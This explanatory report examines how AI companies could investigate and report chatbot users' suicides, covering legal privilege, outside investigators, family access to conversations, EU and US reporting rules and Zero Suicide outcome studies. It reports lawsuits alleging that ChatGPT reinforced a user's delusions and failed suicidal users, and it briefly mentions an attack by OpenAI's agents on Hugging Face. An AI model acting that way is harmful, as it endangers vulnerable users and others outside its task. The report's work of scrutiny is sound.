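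Families may make very specific requests. Laura Reiley, for example, asked OpenAI to let researchers read the conversations of users who have died. Giacomazzo reports that Reiley rejected Sam Altman's reply that OpenAI relies on experts who are unsure how best to handle such crises. The company's promise of stronger safeguards may be worthwhile, but it does not meet her request.

### Conditions for an honest review

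Staff need a written promise that nothing they tell investigators will lead to dismissal, discipline or a worse appraisal. Line managers and human resources should not have access to interview notes. The promise should also cover contractors, since a company can punish them by letting a contract lapse. A promise cannot bind a court, so interviewers should explain at the start that legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications out of court, may not cover the notes.

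Investigators also need to be independent of the product team. After OpenAI's study with MIT found that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes, its safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small. The idea stalled for months. An investigator whose pay or promotion depended on that team would face the same pressure and have a more damaging finding to deliver. The lead investigator should report to a board committee with no executives, and only that committee should be able to remove the investigator.

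An independent inquiry is of little use if it stops at middle management. Investigators should be able to read launch approvals, test results and executives' messages about a release, and to interview the chief executive. They can ask the executive the same questions they ask the reviewer: what did you know, what alternatives did you have, and who objected? The report should give the job title of the person who made each decision and record any executive's refusal to be interviewed.

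Support for staff should start before the interviews. Researchers call a health worker distressed by an incident a *second victim*, though some dislike the term. Turner and colleagues found that the Gold Coast service offered staff support after all 19 incidents. Mersey Care began holding its first review within 72 hours instead of five working days and released facts earlier to stop rumours. Annual requests for counselling there rose from 283 to 378, which Kaur and colleagues take as a sign that staff felt more able to ask for help.

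Kyriakeli and colleagues found that structured support programmes were feasible and acceptable to staff, but did not establish that they were effective. The programmes are still worth offering. At a chatbot company, the people who need help may include the reviewer who read the user's last messages and the engineers who built the filter. Reviewers should have counselling that is kept confidential from their managers, and time away from flagged chats, which requires enough colleagues to cover the work.

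Senior managers can make all these arrangements fail if they want to, so staff should be able to contact the board committee or a regulator anonymously, with protection from retaliation. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers from advanced models, but it concentrates on catastrophic risk, so an employee reporting one user's death would probably have to rely on more general whistleblower law. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. An AI company should state in every contract that staff and contractors may tell a regulator what they know about a user's death, including after they leave.

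## What courts, families and authorities may see

A useful review of a death might say, "managers raised the threshold for human review to clear a backlog, although two engineers had warned that this would miss users at risk". The company needs that sentence to fix the problem, but if the family sues, their lawyers may be able to obtain it through *discovery*, the stage before an American trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence, and read it to a jury. The company's own lawyers therefore have good reason to advise against writing it down. American hospitals faced the same conflict, which Congress partly resolved in 2005.

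### What the law protects in a hospital

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects *patient safety work product*, mainly reports and analyses that a healthcare provider prepares for and sends to a *patient safety organisation*. These organisations are federally listed outside bodies that collect such material from several providers. A root cause analysis can qualify for protection. Families generally can't obtain protected material through discovery or use it as evidence, even in a state court. The exceptions are narrow. For example, a judge in a criminal case can release the material after reading it in private and finding that it contains evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere.

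The Act does not protect medical records, bills or other original documents, or anything the hospital collects separately from its patient safety system. A family's lawyers can still read the nurse's notes, question the nurse under oath and hire an expert to say what went wrong, but they can't read the hospital's own opinion.

A hospital cannot always keep a document private by putting it in its patient safety system. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act did not cover incident reports that state law required the hospital to keep, even though the hospital had put them in that system. Under this ruling, hospitals can keep less material private when state law requires more reports.

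A consumer AI company is unlikely to qualify for the Act's protection. The Act covers providers that a state has licensed or otherwise authorised to deliver healthcare, and OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT is not a substitute for such care. If OpenAI claimed to provide healthcare to gain the protection, it would expose itself to licensing rules and malpractice claims. It also could not easily set up its own patient safety organisation, because such a body's main activity has to be improving healthcare. A hospital that uses an AI tool can protect its own analysis of an event involving the tool, but this does not cover incidents in which someone was using a chatbot at home.

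### What an AI company can keep private

AI companies have only the ordinary legal protections available to any business. *Attorney–client privilege* covers confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for legal advice. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege can cover lawyers' interviews with ordinary employees, but not the facts the employees describe. An engineer who told a company lawyer about an ignored warning must still answer truthfully when the family's lawyer asks about the warning.

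The *work-product* rule protects documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A court can still order the company to hand over factual material if the other side has a substantial need for it and no reasonable alternative, but the rule strongly protects the lawyers' own opinions.

Neither rule suits a review meant mainly to make a product safer. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its law firm hire the security company Mandiant to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers' lawyers, because Mandiant already worked for the bank and would have written much the same report without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. A safety review needs to be shared widely, but that sharing helped the customers' lawyers win the argument.

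Companies have responded by letting lawyers control the investigation more tightly. For a 2023 study, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a report, or to leave out recommendations, and limited direct contact between investigators and the company's security staff. If an AI company handled a user's death this way, the people who maintain its classifiers might never learn which one had failed.

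It would help to run two inquiries, as the retailer Target did after a data breach in 2013. One team investigated for ordinary business purposes and another worked for the lawyers, and a court largely upheld the privilege for the second team's work. An AI company's safety staff could likewise write a factual review, assuming that a court may read it, while the company's lawyers separately assess whether it is liable. The review should avoid legal terms such as "negligent", which its authors aren't qualified to apply, but include the ignored warning.

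Some American courts have recognised a further privilege for honest self-criticism, but most have not. A California appeal court rejected it in 1996, which matters because the coordinated cases against OpenAI are in that state.

Companies also worry that fixing a product will look like an admission that it was dangerous. The rule on *subsequent remedial measures* bars plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that the company was at fault. In federal courts the rule also covers claims that a product was defective. California's version is narrower, because the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict product liability, where a plaintiff has to prove a defect but not carelessness. The court thought a mass manufacturer would improve its product anyway, because leaving the defect in place would bring more lawsuits.

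The suits that Tech Justice Law filed in October 2026 claim both negligence and product liability. If a judge accepts that ChatGPT is a product, which OpenAI disputes, the families might be able to use a later safeguard as evidence for the product liability claim but not for the negligence claim. Even the federal rule mainly protects the repair itself, and many courts allow plaintiffs to use the investigation that led to it.

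### Protected investigations in aviation and English healthcare

Aviation protects some investigations much more strongly by assigning them to an outside body. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates plane crashes in the United States, and federal law bars the use of its final report as evidence in civil claims for damages. The investigators' factual reports are public, and courts can admit them. A family therefore learns what happened from the Board, but has to prove fault with its own experts. The law also restricts the release of cockpit recordings, but the Board publishes a transcript of the parts relevant to the accident. A similar compromise might suit a user's conversations with a chatbot.

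Near misses go through a separate system. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report them in confidence to NASA, which removes names before it analyses the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has no power to punish pilots, which is probably one reason they trust it.

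England has a similar arrangement for healthcare. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which gained its current legal powers in October 2023, can require people to give it information and generally must not disclose what they tell it. A coroner who wants this material must persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the likely damage to future investigations. HSSIB publishes its findings but does not assign blame. In 2025 the government announced plans to move HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission. This could make staff less willing to talk, because the Commission is a regulator that can prosecute healthcare providers.

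HSSIB's protection does not cover patients' records or the much larger number of reviews that NHS trusts carry out themselves. In both countries, then, investigators from outside the organisation under investigation have the strongest secrecy protections. An AI company that wanted to keep its internal analysis out of court would be asking for something closer to the American hospital rule, but without being licensed and accredited as hospitals are.

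### The case against more secrecy

Discovery may be the only way for families to learn the facts. A hospital patient's relatives can usually obtain the medical record through the executor of the estate and complain to outside bodies, but a chatbot user's relatives can do neither.

A transcript can show that a chatbot replied badly, but only internal records can show whether the company knew its safeguards were weak. For example, the Habib family's complaint alleges that ChatGPT's safeguards are insufficient for developing minds, according to Tech Justice Law. OpenAI has denied a similar claim in the Raine case. To settle the disagreement, a court would need test results, staff warnings and the reasons for launching the model, and a broad new privilege could hide all of these.

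A privilege could also be easy to abuse. A company might label every embarrassing email part of a safety review, and the family would have to spend months arguing over each document. Supporters of a privilege reply that without one the company won't write the analysis, so the family loses nothing it would otherwise have had. This is a reasonable argument for protecting new opinions, but not records that would exist anyway.

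The evidence that a privilege improves safety is also thin. In 2019 the US health department's inspector general found that 59 per cent of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those considered it valuable. But that was the hospitals' opinion, and the survey did not measure whether protected reviews were more honest or led to fewer deaths.

If legislators do create a protection for AI companies, they should limit it to investigators' opinions and notes of interviews with staff. The conversations, logs, model versions and launch records should remain open to discovery. A company should also lose the protection if it fails to give the family a prompt factual account or send the full analysis to an outside body, so that the law does not protect a company that has neither learned from the incident nor told anyone about it.

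### Telling the family

The best-known evidence on openness with families comes from the University of Michigan's health system. In 2001 it began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. Where its reviewers thought the care had been reasonable, it explained why and defended the staff. In a 2010 study, Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared the periods before and after the full programme began.

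| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient visits or stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month per 100,000 patient visits or stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Claims fell by about 36 per cent and lawsuits by about 65 per cent, while the average monthly cost of liability fell by more than half. This doesn't prove that disclosure was the reason, because the study had no comparison hospital and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan towards the end of the period.

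A later study of four Massachusetts hospitals, published in 2018, did use comparison hospitals. Claims or legal defence costs improved at some of the four and did not change significantly at others. Liability trends did not worsen at any of them. Openness therefore probably doesn't cause the flood of lawsuits that many lawyers fear, and it may reduce the number of lawsuits.

An AI company may not see the same savings. Michigan law requires patients to give a hospital about six months' notice before they sue, so the hospital had time to investigate and talk to them. A chatbot company may first hear of a death when the family sues. It would also be negotiating with people who never chose it as a caregiver and who may blame it for keeping a secret from them. A death that becomes national news may also damage a company's reputation much more than a typical malpractice claim would, which makes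 its executives more cautious about what they admit.

The company could still borrow the basic steps. Once a relative has proved their identity, it should quickly confirm whether it holds any conversations and promise not to delete them. It should name someone the family can call and give a date for the results of the review. After the review, it should explain what the chatbot and the safeguards did, including anything that reflects badly on the company. It should not make an offer of money depend on the family's silence about those facts, because a confidential settlement would stop other families and companies from learning about the danger.

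### Who may read a dead user's conversations

Disputes over transcripts have reached court. Suzanne Adams's son killed her and himself in Connecticut in August 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that the chatbot had reinforced his delusions about her and that the company had refused to hand over the full conversations. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it would review the filings. The estate's position was especially difficult because the account belonged to the son, not to Adams.

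Most American states have adopted a uniform law on dead people's digital accounts, which was drafted in 2015 without chatbots in mind. It generally lets an executor read the content of emails and private messages only if the dead person agreed, for example in a will or through an account setting. Executors can get access to other kinds of files more easily. A chatbot conversation looks like a private message but involves no second person whose privacy could suffer, so there is a good argument for treating it more like a diary.

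Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a broader view in a 2018 case about Facebook. A 15-year-old girl had died in 2012, and her parents wanted to read her messages to find out whether she had meant to end her life. The court ruled that they had inherited her contract with Facebook, including access to her account, just as they would have inherited her letters.

Laura Reiley wants OpenAI to give access to researchers as well as relatives. She already has the conversations of her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg. NPR reports that Sophie's best friend found them on Sophie's laptop months after her death, and that the family decided not to sue but shared the nearly 1,800 pages with NPR. Reiley says she would gladly give them to researchers who want to learn what moves a person from vague suicidal thoughts to acting on a plan, according to TMZ's *Sam Altman Ripped By Suicide Victim's Mother* (2026).

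Sam Altman objects that opening private chats to researchers would violate users' privacy. In her October essay, Reiley called this objection "a little rich" because OpenAI and other technology companies earn money from advertising that draws on personal information. According to Giacomazzo, she also pointed out that researchers have been asking for this kind of data.

Altman's objection is stronger than Reiley allows, even though his company is awkwardly placed to make it. Sophie kept her conversations from those closest to her. Other users may be hiding theirs from the relative who would later give permission, such as a violent husband or a parent who rejects a gay child. Their conversations also contain other people's secrets. These privacy concerns justify controlling access, but they don't justify refusing it in every case. A company could require the executor's consent, approval from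 an independent ethics committee, and secure computers from which researchers cannot copy the text. It could turn down a request if the conversations suggest that the user feared the person giving consent.

The simplest improvement is to ask chatbot users, while they are alive, whether someone they name may read their conversations after they die and, separately, whether researchers may study them. Apple and Facebook already let people name someone to manage or open their account after death. Few users would probably respond, and those in crisis might be the least likely to, but their answers would settle some cases without argument.

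To answer Reiley's research question, researchers would also need to compare dead users' conversations with those of surviving users who had suicidal thoughts. Survivors can consent for themselves, so OpenAI could start recruiting them now without resolving the harder question about the dead.

### Which reports a single death triggers

A company that learns of a user's suicide may have to tell several authorities or none, depending mainly on where the user lived and how the law classifies the product. The main rules, as of early December 2026, are listed below.

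| Rule | Status | Deadline after a death | Does one user's suicide count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Applies since August 2026, but the main rules on high-risk systems start in December 2027 | 10 days | Only if the chatbot is a high-risk system, which most are not |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code for general-purpose models | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 10 days under the code | Probably, if the company thinks the model contributed |
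| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Almost never |
| New York RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | Almost never |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026, first annual reports due in July 2027 | None | No, companies report crisis referrals and not deaths |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act is the most detailed of these reporting rules. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, sets three deadlines, counted from the day the company becomes aware of a serious incident. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a *widespread infringement* (broadly, a breach of the law that harms people in several member states), ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report other incidents. It must report sooner if it establishes a causal link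 between the AI system and the incident, and if someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects such a link. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later, so the ten-day limit need not conflict with a careful review lasting 45 business days.

The company must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it must not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of what caused the incident. Engineers should therefore experiment on a copy and keep the original unchanged.

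Article 73's start date is confusing because the EU has postponed other parts of the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Article 73, and according to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that the new law did not postpone have applied since 2 August 2026.

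However, Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that define them. The reporting duty is therefore formally in effect but probably applies to few or no systems before December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October, likewise gives August 2026 as the general start date and the two later dates for high-risk systems. Systems already on the market when those rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although a chatbot might not stay exempt for long.

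Official guidance is also late. The European Commission had to issue it by 2 August 2025 but published only a draft that September, in its *AI Act* (2025) consultation. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still described the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus.

Article 73 would not cover most suicides involving ChatGPT even in 2028, because the Act does not list general assistants as a high-risk use. A chatbot sold as a medical device might be high-risk, but its maker would report a death under the EU's separate rules for medical devices, which also allow ten days.

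Article 55 of the Act seems more likely to apply. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. The Commission's draft guidance does not cover this duty, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out. The reporting deadlines are in a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. It gives companies ten days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

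This duty is weakened by its dependence on the company's own view of the cause. A developer that insists its chatbot played no part in a suicide can conclude that it has nothing to report, which is easier to do if it investigates less. The AI Office could fix this by adopting the hospital rule that an unclear case counts until an analysis shows otherwise. It is also uncertain whether a developer has to report a death outside the EU.

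The European Union's AI Office can collect evidence itself instead of relying on what companies send. It has power over chatbots whose maker also built the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. It can inspect offices, question staff, demand access to the system and order a company to keep its data. It can use these powers after a complaint, so a European family that suspects a breach of the AI Act could ask it to have the evidence preserved. The family would have no right to see what the inspectors found, but the Office must publish the main content of any decision against the company.

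*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, how these affected the EU, and what the companies changed as a result. The Commission asked after incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. There is no sign so far that the questions covered users' deaths.

American reporting laws focus even more on catastrophes. None of the categories of reportable incident in California's SB 53 obviously fits one user's suicide, and the law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but its final version adopts California's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. A chatbot that gave dangerous replies to dozens of suicidal users, one at a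 time, would probably not trigger a report under either law.

SB 243 is the only one of these laws written for companion chatbots, and it may not cover ChatGPT. From July 2027, companies will have to report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to a crisis service, and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals could rise because more users are in distress, because detection has improved or because the classifier raises more false alarms. Companies don't have to report what happened to users afterwards. California could make the reports far more useful by also requiring the number of deaths and serious injuries each company learned of, and how many it investigated.

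### A shared database or an outside investigator

No law requires companies to learn from one another's cases. One proposal is a confidential database, modelled on NASA's system for pilots, to which every developer would send its reviews. An independent body would remove identifying details, look for patterns and warn the whole industry. If three companies each had two cases in which a memory feature repeated a user's hopeless statements back to them, each company might miss the pattern, but the database would contain all six cases.

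Sidhu and colleagues found no agreement on what AI incident reports are for. Some people want enough detail to establish causes, while others want only a short alert so that an authority knows where to look. They also note that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from supposedly anonymised data. A conversation about someone's job, illness and family would be particularly easy to recognise. The database should therefore hold structured findings, such as the type of reply, the safeguards that ran and the fix, while the company keeps the transcripts.

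The companies are also hard to disguise. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but anyone in the industry could guess which developer had reported a fault in a feature that only one chatbot offers. A company that voluntarily gives a privileged analysis to an outside body usually loses the privilege. Companies may also worry about competition law. Congress dealt with both legal problems in a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, so it has written such exemptions before.

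Hospitals' experience suggests that a database needs a common format from the start. The 2005 Act also provided for a national network of patient safety databases, but it published no data until 2019, partly because hospitals and patient safety organisations recorded events differently.

The alternative is an independent investigator like the NTSB, with power to obtain logs, test the original model and interview staff. It could examine several companies' products in one inquiry and would not have to rely on anyone volunteering a damaging report. When the NTSB investigates a crash, the manufacturer's engineers help with the technical work, but the Board alone decides the probable cause. This division of work would suit AI well, because outsiders will need the developer's help to understand the system.

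Checking companies' claims independently has some political support. In November a group of European organisations and researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to do this, because the most demanding duties on AI developers depend on what the developers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that they also asked the EU to back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Their letter was mainly about cyberattacks and loss of control, so such a body might well ignore individual users unless its founders explicitly included them in its remit.

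Opponents can fairly say that an investigator would be slow and expensive, and would hold records of extremely sensitive conversations. Even a hundred full investigations would cover only a tiny fraction of cases, because tens of thousands of suicides a year are expected among ChatGPT's users whatever the chatbot does. Jurisdiction is another difficulty, since the user may have lived in Lebanon while the logs and engineers are in California. AI has no equivalent of the aviation treaty under which the country where a plane crashed normally leads the inquiry and the country that built it has a right to take part.

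Starting with an investigator still seems better than starting with a voluntary database, because the database would depend on companies doing honest reviews, and outsiders cannot currently tell whether they do. The investigator could begin by examining perhaps 20 deaths a year across several companies, including some chosen at random from cases the companies had decided not to investigate. It would give each family a factual account, publish the technical findings without private details, and keep staff interviews confidential. Its first reports would also show which facts a shared database needs to record.

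## What the Zero Suicide studies found

An outside investigator could find out why a safeguard failed one person, but finding out whether fewer people died after the company fixed it requires counting deaths in a whole population before and after the change. Several health systems have made such counts while running Zero Suicide, the programme that the Gold Coast service combined with restorative just culture. Suicides or attempts fell in most of them, but the best-known figures are based on very few deaths, and other changes could explain part of the fall.

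### How the programme began

Henry Ford Health System, a Detroit nonprofit, started the programme in 2001 under the name Perfect Depression Care. In *How We Dramatically Reduced Suicide*, Coffey and Coffey (2016) describe eliminating suicide as an "audacious goal" that they used to improve the whole mental health service. The idea came from a nurse, who remarked that no patient would die by suicide if the care were perfect, according to the American Medical Association article *Born in Detroit, this suicide-prevention model works nationwide*. The article also reports that some colleagues thought the goal unrealistic or even ridiculous.

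A national task force later studied Henry Ford and similar programmes and named the approach Zero Suicide. Michael Hogan, who co-led the task force, sets out the approach's seven parts in *Suicide Prevention*, an article for health policymakers (Hogan and Goldstein Grumet, 2016). Four parts concern clinical care and three concern management (Brodsky, Spruch-Feiner and Stanley, 2018, *The Zero Suicide Model*).

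| Part | Type | What the health system does |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Management | Senior managers commit to reducing suicide and support staff who lose a patient |
| Train | Management | Teaches each member of staff the skills their role requires |
| Identify | Clinical | Screens patients and fully assesses those who may be at risk |
| Engage | Clinical | Agrees a safety plan with the patient and keeps in regular contact |
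| Treat | Clinical | Offers therapy aimed at suicidal thoughts, not only at the underlying illness |
| Transition | Clinical | Calls, writes or visits after a discharge or a missed appointment |
| Improve | Management | Measures care and outcomes, and changes its procedures |

A *safety plan* is a short list that a patient and clinician write together in 30 to 45 minutes. It covers the patient's warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. The "transition" part addresses a large gap in ordinary care. Hogan and Goldstein Grumet report that in 2015 only 51 per cent of American patients attended an outpatient appointment within a week of leaving a psychiatric hospital.

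Researchers have tested some parts of Zero Suicide in randomised trials. Brodsky and colleagues cite a trial in five countries in which people received a one-hour information session and follow-up contact after leaving an emergency department. Fewer of them died by suicide over the next 18 months than in the control group. The evidence on follow-up is mixed, though. In a review of 11 studies, only five found a significant fall in suicidal behaviour. A package can also fail even if its parts work, for example because busy staff skip them.

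### Thirty-one deaths in Detroit

Henry Ford's results are usually given as a percentage, but *An Update on Perfect Depression Care*, a letter from its team, also gives the number of deaths.

| Period | Suicides | Rate per 100,000 patients a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000, before the programme | 13 | 97 |
| 2001, the first year | 3 | 41 |
| 2002–2009 | 15 | 19 |

The suicide rate fell by 80 per cent. Hogan and Goldstein Grumet give 75 per cent, because their later period includes 2001 and 2010. The service was growing, and an influx of patients with milder problems would have lowered the rate without making anyone safer. That can't fully explain the fall, because the number of suicides also fell, from 6.5 a year to just under two.

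The service treated between 6,168 and 10,831 eligible patients a year, according to *Collecting Mortality Data to Drive Real-Time Improvement in Suicide Prevention* (2013). One suicide therefore changed the yearly rate by 9 to 16 per 100,000. In 2009 Henry Ford had no suicides among these patients, a result that made the programme famous. If the underlying rate had stayed at 19 per 100,000 from 2002 to 2009, each year would have had about a 15 per cent chance of no suicides, and the chance of at least one such year in the eight would have been roughly three in four.

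In 2010 the rate jumped to about 48 per 100,000, but that means only four or five deaths, so neither the jump nor the earlier zero is good evidence that the care had changed. Brian Ahmedani, who studies Henry Ford's figures, told WGBH's *What Happens If You Try to Prevent Every Single Suicide* (2015) that by 2015 the rate was 20 per 100,000, still 80 per cent below the starting point.

The letter gives a 95 per cent interval equivalent to a fall of 76 to 84 per cent, which is far too narrow for so few deaths. A standard calculation from 13 and 15 deaths gives a fall of about 58 to 91 per cent. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but the 80 per cent figure is a rough estimate.

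The bigger weakness is that the baseline covers only two years, 1999 and 2000. If the suicide rate was unusually high in those years, it would have fallen somewhat anyway. The team did not go further back because Michigan classified deaths differently before 1999. The study also had no comparison group, although the AMA notes that suicide was becoming more common in Michigan's general population at the time. The team called the finding preliminary.

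### A fall by 65 per cent and a fall to 65 per cent

Centerstone, a large mental health nonprofit in Tennessee, was an early adopter. It reprogrammed its electronic records so that staff had to screen every patient for suicide risk. According to Centerstone, patients who gave certain answers came in more often, and if one missed an appointment and didn't answer the phone within minutes, the software alerted a crisis team.

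Hogan and Goldstein Grumet report that Centerstone's suicide rate fell by about 65 per cent in two years, from 31 to 11 per 100,000. They cite a personal communication from a Centerstone employee. *Zero Suicide One Pager*, from Arizona's Medicaid agency (AHCCCS), gives a fall from 35 to 13 over three years. The two versions are similar, but neither includes the number of deaths, a comparison group or rates over a longer period.

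Centerstone also developed a new system for counting patients' suicides as part of the programme, according to the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Surveillance Success Story* (2018). Better counting normally finds more deaths, so the new system probably didn't cause the fall. But the change makes the earlier and later figures harder to compare, and Centerstone's result is promising but anecdotal.

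The Gold Coast service in Australia published a much more detailed study. *Efficacy of the Zero Suicide framework in reducing recurrent suicide attempts* (Stapelberg, Sveticic and colleagues, 2020) covers 737 hospital visits after a suicide attempt, by 604 people, in the second half of 2017. Staff placed the person on a "suicide prevention pathway" after 293 of these visits, but not after the other 444. The pathway consisted of assessment, safety planning and face-to-face follow-up, and lasted about 16 days on average.

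Within 90 days, 42 of the 293 (14 per cent) were followed by another visit for a suicide attempt, compared with 102 of the 444 (23 per cent). The difference was largest in the first two weeks, when most people on the pathway were still seeing staff.

Stapelberg and colleagues also modelled the time between attempts and found that the pathway reduced the risk of another attempt by about 35 per cent, to about 65 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. The Zero Suicide Alliance, which promotes the approach, reports this as a 65 per cent reduction. Porter, Dabkowski and colleagues (2022) do the same in *Compliance with the Zero Suicide Initiative by Mental Health Clinicians*, citing it next to Centerstone's 65 per cent as if the two results matched.

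Even the smaller figure may be too high, because nobody assigned people to the pathway at random. Some people not on it had declined follow-up, and people who refuse help may be at higher risk. Staff were also much less likely to choose the pathway for people with a personality disorder, whose risk of another attempt was up to 2.7 times as high. The model adjusts for that diagnosis, but not for everything else a clinician notices in an emergency department.

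The model also makes care without the pathway look worse than it was. It covers ten years of hospital visits, but only for people who came to hospital after an attempt in late 2017, so every earlier visit in the data was certain to be followed by another. Nearly all those earlier visits took place before the pathway existed. The 90-day comparison avoids this problem because all its visits come from the same six months.

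Stapelberg and colleagues say that their results do not establish cause. They also couldn't tell whether someone who never came back had died, though they think this was too rare to matter much. The service's *Implementing a systems approach to suicide prevention in a mental health service* also reports a 23 per cent fall in deaths between 2013–2016 and 2017–2019, but does not give the number of deaths. A newer study by the service, *Descriptive analysis of 1,048 presentations in the first five years* (Branjerdporn, McCosker and colleagues, 2024), extends the record to children and teenagers, but because it is descriptive, it cannot show whether the programme worked.

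### Six health systems over eight years

The largest study, *Zero Suicide Model Implementation and Suicide Attempt Rates in Outpatient Mental Health* (Ahmedani, Penfold and colleagues, 2025), covers six American health systems (Henry Ford and five regions of Kaiser Permanente) from 2012 to 2019. In a typical month, 309,107 people aged 13 or over had an outpatient mental health appointment.

For each month, Ahmedani and colleagues counted how many of the patients who had an appointment attempted suicide or died by suicide within the next 90 days. They identified attempts from medical records and insurance claims, and deaths from government records. They included patients the programme never reached. This makes the measured effect smaller than the effect on patients who received the programme, but it stops a health system from improving its results by leaving out difficult patients.

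Four of the systems, which the study calls A to D, started the programme between 2016 and 2019, so the researchers could use an *interrupted time series*, a design that compares the level and trend of a rate before and after a change. Comparing only the averages can mislead if the rate was already falling, as it was on the VA's wards before the checklist.

The statistical method, *segmented regression*, fits one straight line to the months before the start and lets the line jump and change direction afterwards:

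expected rate = *a* + *b* × (months since January 2012) + *c* + *d* × (months since the start)

Here *a* is the rate at the beginning of the study and *b* is the monthly trend before the programme. The last two terms apply only after the programme starts, where *c* is the jump in the first month and *d* is the change in the trend. If the programme worked gradually, *d* should be negative.

In system A, the estimates were *a* = 8.86, *b* = 0.44, *c* = −4.38 and *d* = −0.69. If the old trend had continued, the rate would have reached about 51 per 100,000 by the end of 2019. With the jump and two years of the new trend, the modeled rate is about 30. The estimated effect is the difference of 21, so it depends heavily on whether the old trend would have continued.

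The table gives the trends in attempts, including deaths, per 100,000 patients a month. The trend afterwards is the sum of the two columns before it.

| System | Start | Trend before | Change in trend | Trend afterwards | Significant fall in the trend of deaths alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | December 2017 | +0.44 | −0.69 | −0.25 | No |
| B | April 2019 | −0.11 | −0.65 | −0.76 | Yes |
| C | April 2017 | +0.04 | −0.13 | −0.09 | Yes |
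| D | October 2016 | −0.24 | +0.23 | −0.01 | No |

The trend in attempts improved significantly in A, B and C, but not in D. The trend in deaths improved significantly only in B and C, although the study had little power to detect a change in A and D because deaths are so rare. The Associated Press report *Suicides and attempts fall in health systems implementing the 'Zero Suicide Model'* (Johnson, 2025) states that both suicides and attempts fell in three locations, which is more than the study established.

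The size of the effect also varied widely. By the end of 2019, system A's rate was about 40 per cent below the forecast from its old trend, while system C's was about 8 per cent below.

### How far to trust the trends

System B has the steepest fall and the least data. It started in April 2019, so it has at most nine monthly figures after the start, and three quarterly figures for deaths. The monthly figures also overlap. Someone with appointments in May, June and July who attempted suicide in August would count towards all three months. The model allows for this, but nine overlapping months contain much less information than nine separate ones. If the new trend had continued, system B would have had no attempts within about three and a half years, which is implausible.

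System A has two years of later data, but its earlier trend looks odd. Its modeled rate more than quadrupled in six years, from about 9 to about 40. Some of that rise may be due to better recording, because American health systems switched to new diagnosis codes in October 2015, and Ahmedani and colleagues note that the old codes probably missed more suicide attempts.

They argue that this makes their results conservative, because the true rate before the programme was higher than the recorded one. That is right for a comparison of average levels, but in a comparison of trends the bias can instead exaggerate the programme's effect. If the new codes created an artificial rise, the model projects that rise into the future, and the end of the rise then looks like an effect of the programme.

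System D was the first of the four to start. Its median rate was 35.0 before the programme and 34.3 after. Ahmedani and colleagues describe this as a "sustained lower" rate, which seems generous, since the rate had been falling before the programme and then levelled off. They suggest that the system introduced the programme slowly, and that staff paying more attention to suicide recorded more attempts. Both explanations are plausible, but the second could apply to any system where the programme appears to fail.

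System C is the most convincing case, though its improvement is the smallest of the three. Its old trend was nearly flat, it has almost three years of later data, and the change in its trend is the least likely of the four to be due to chance.

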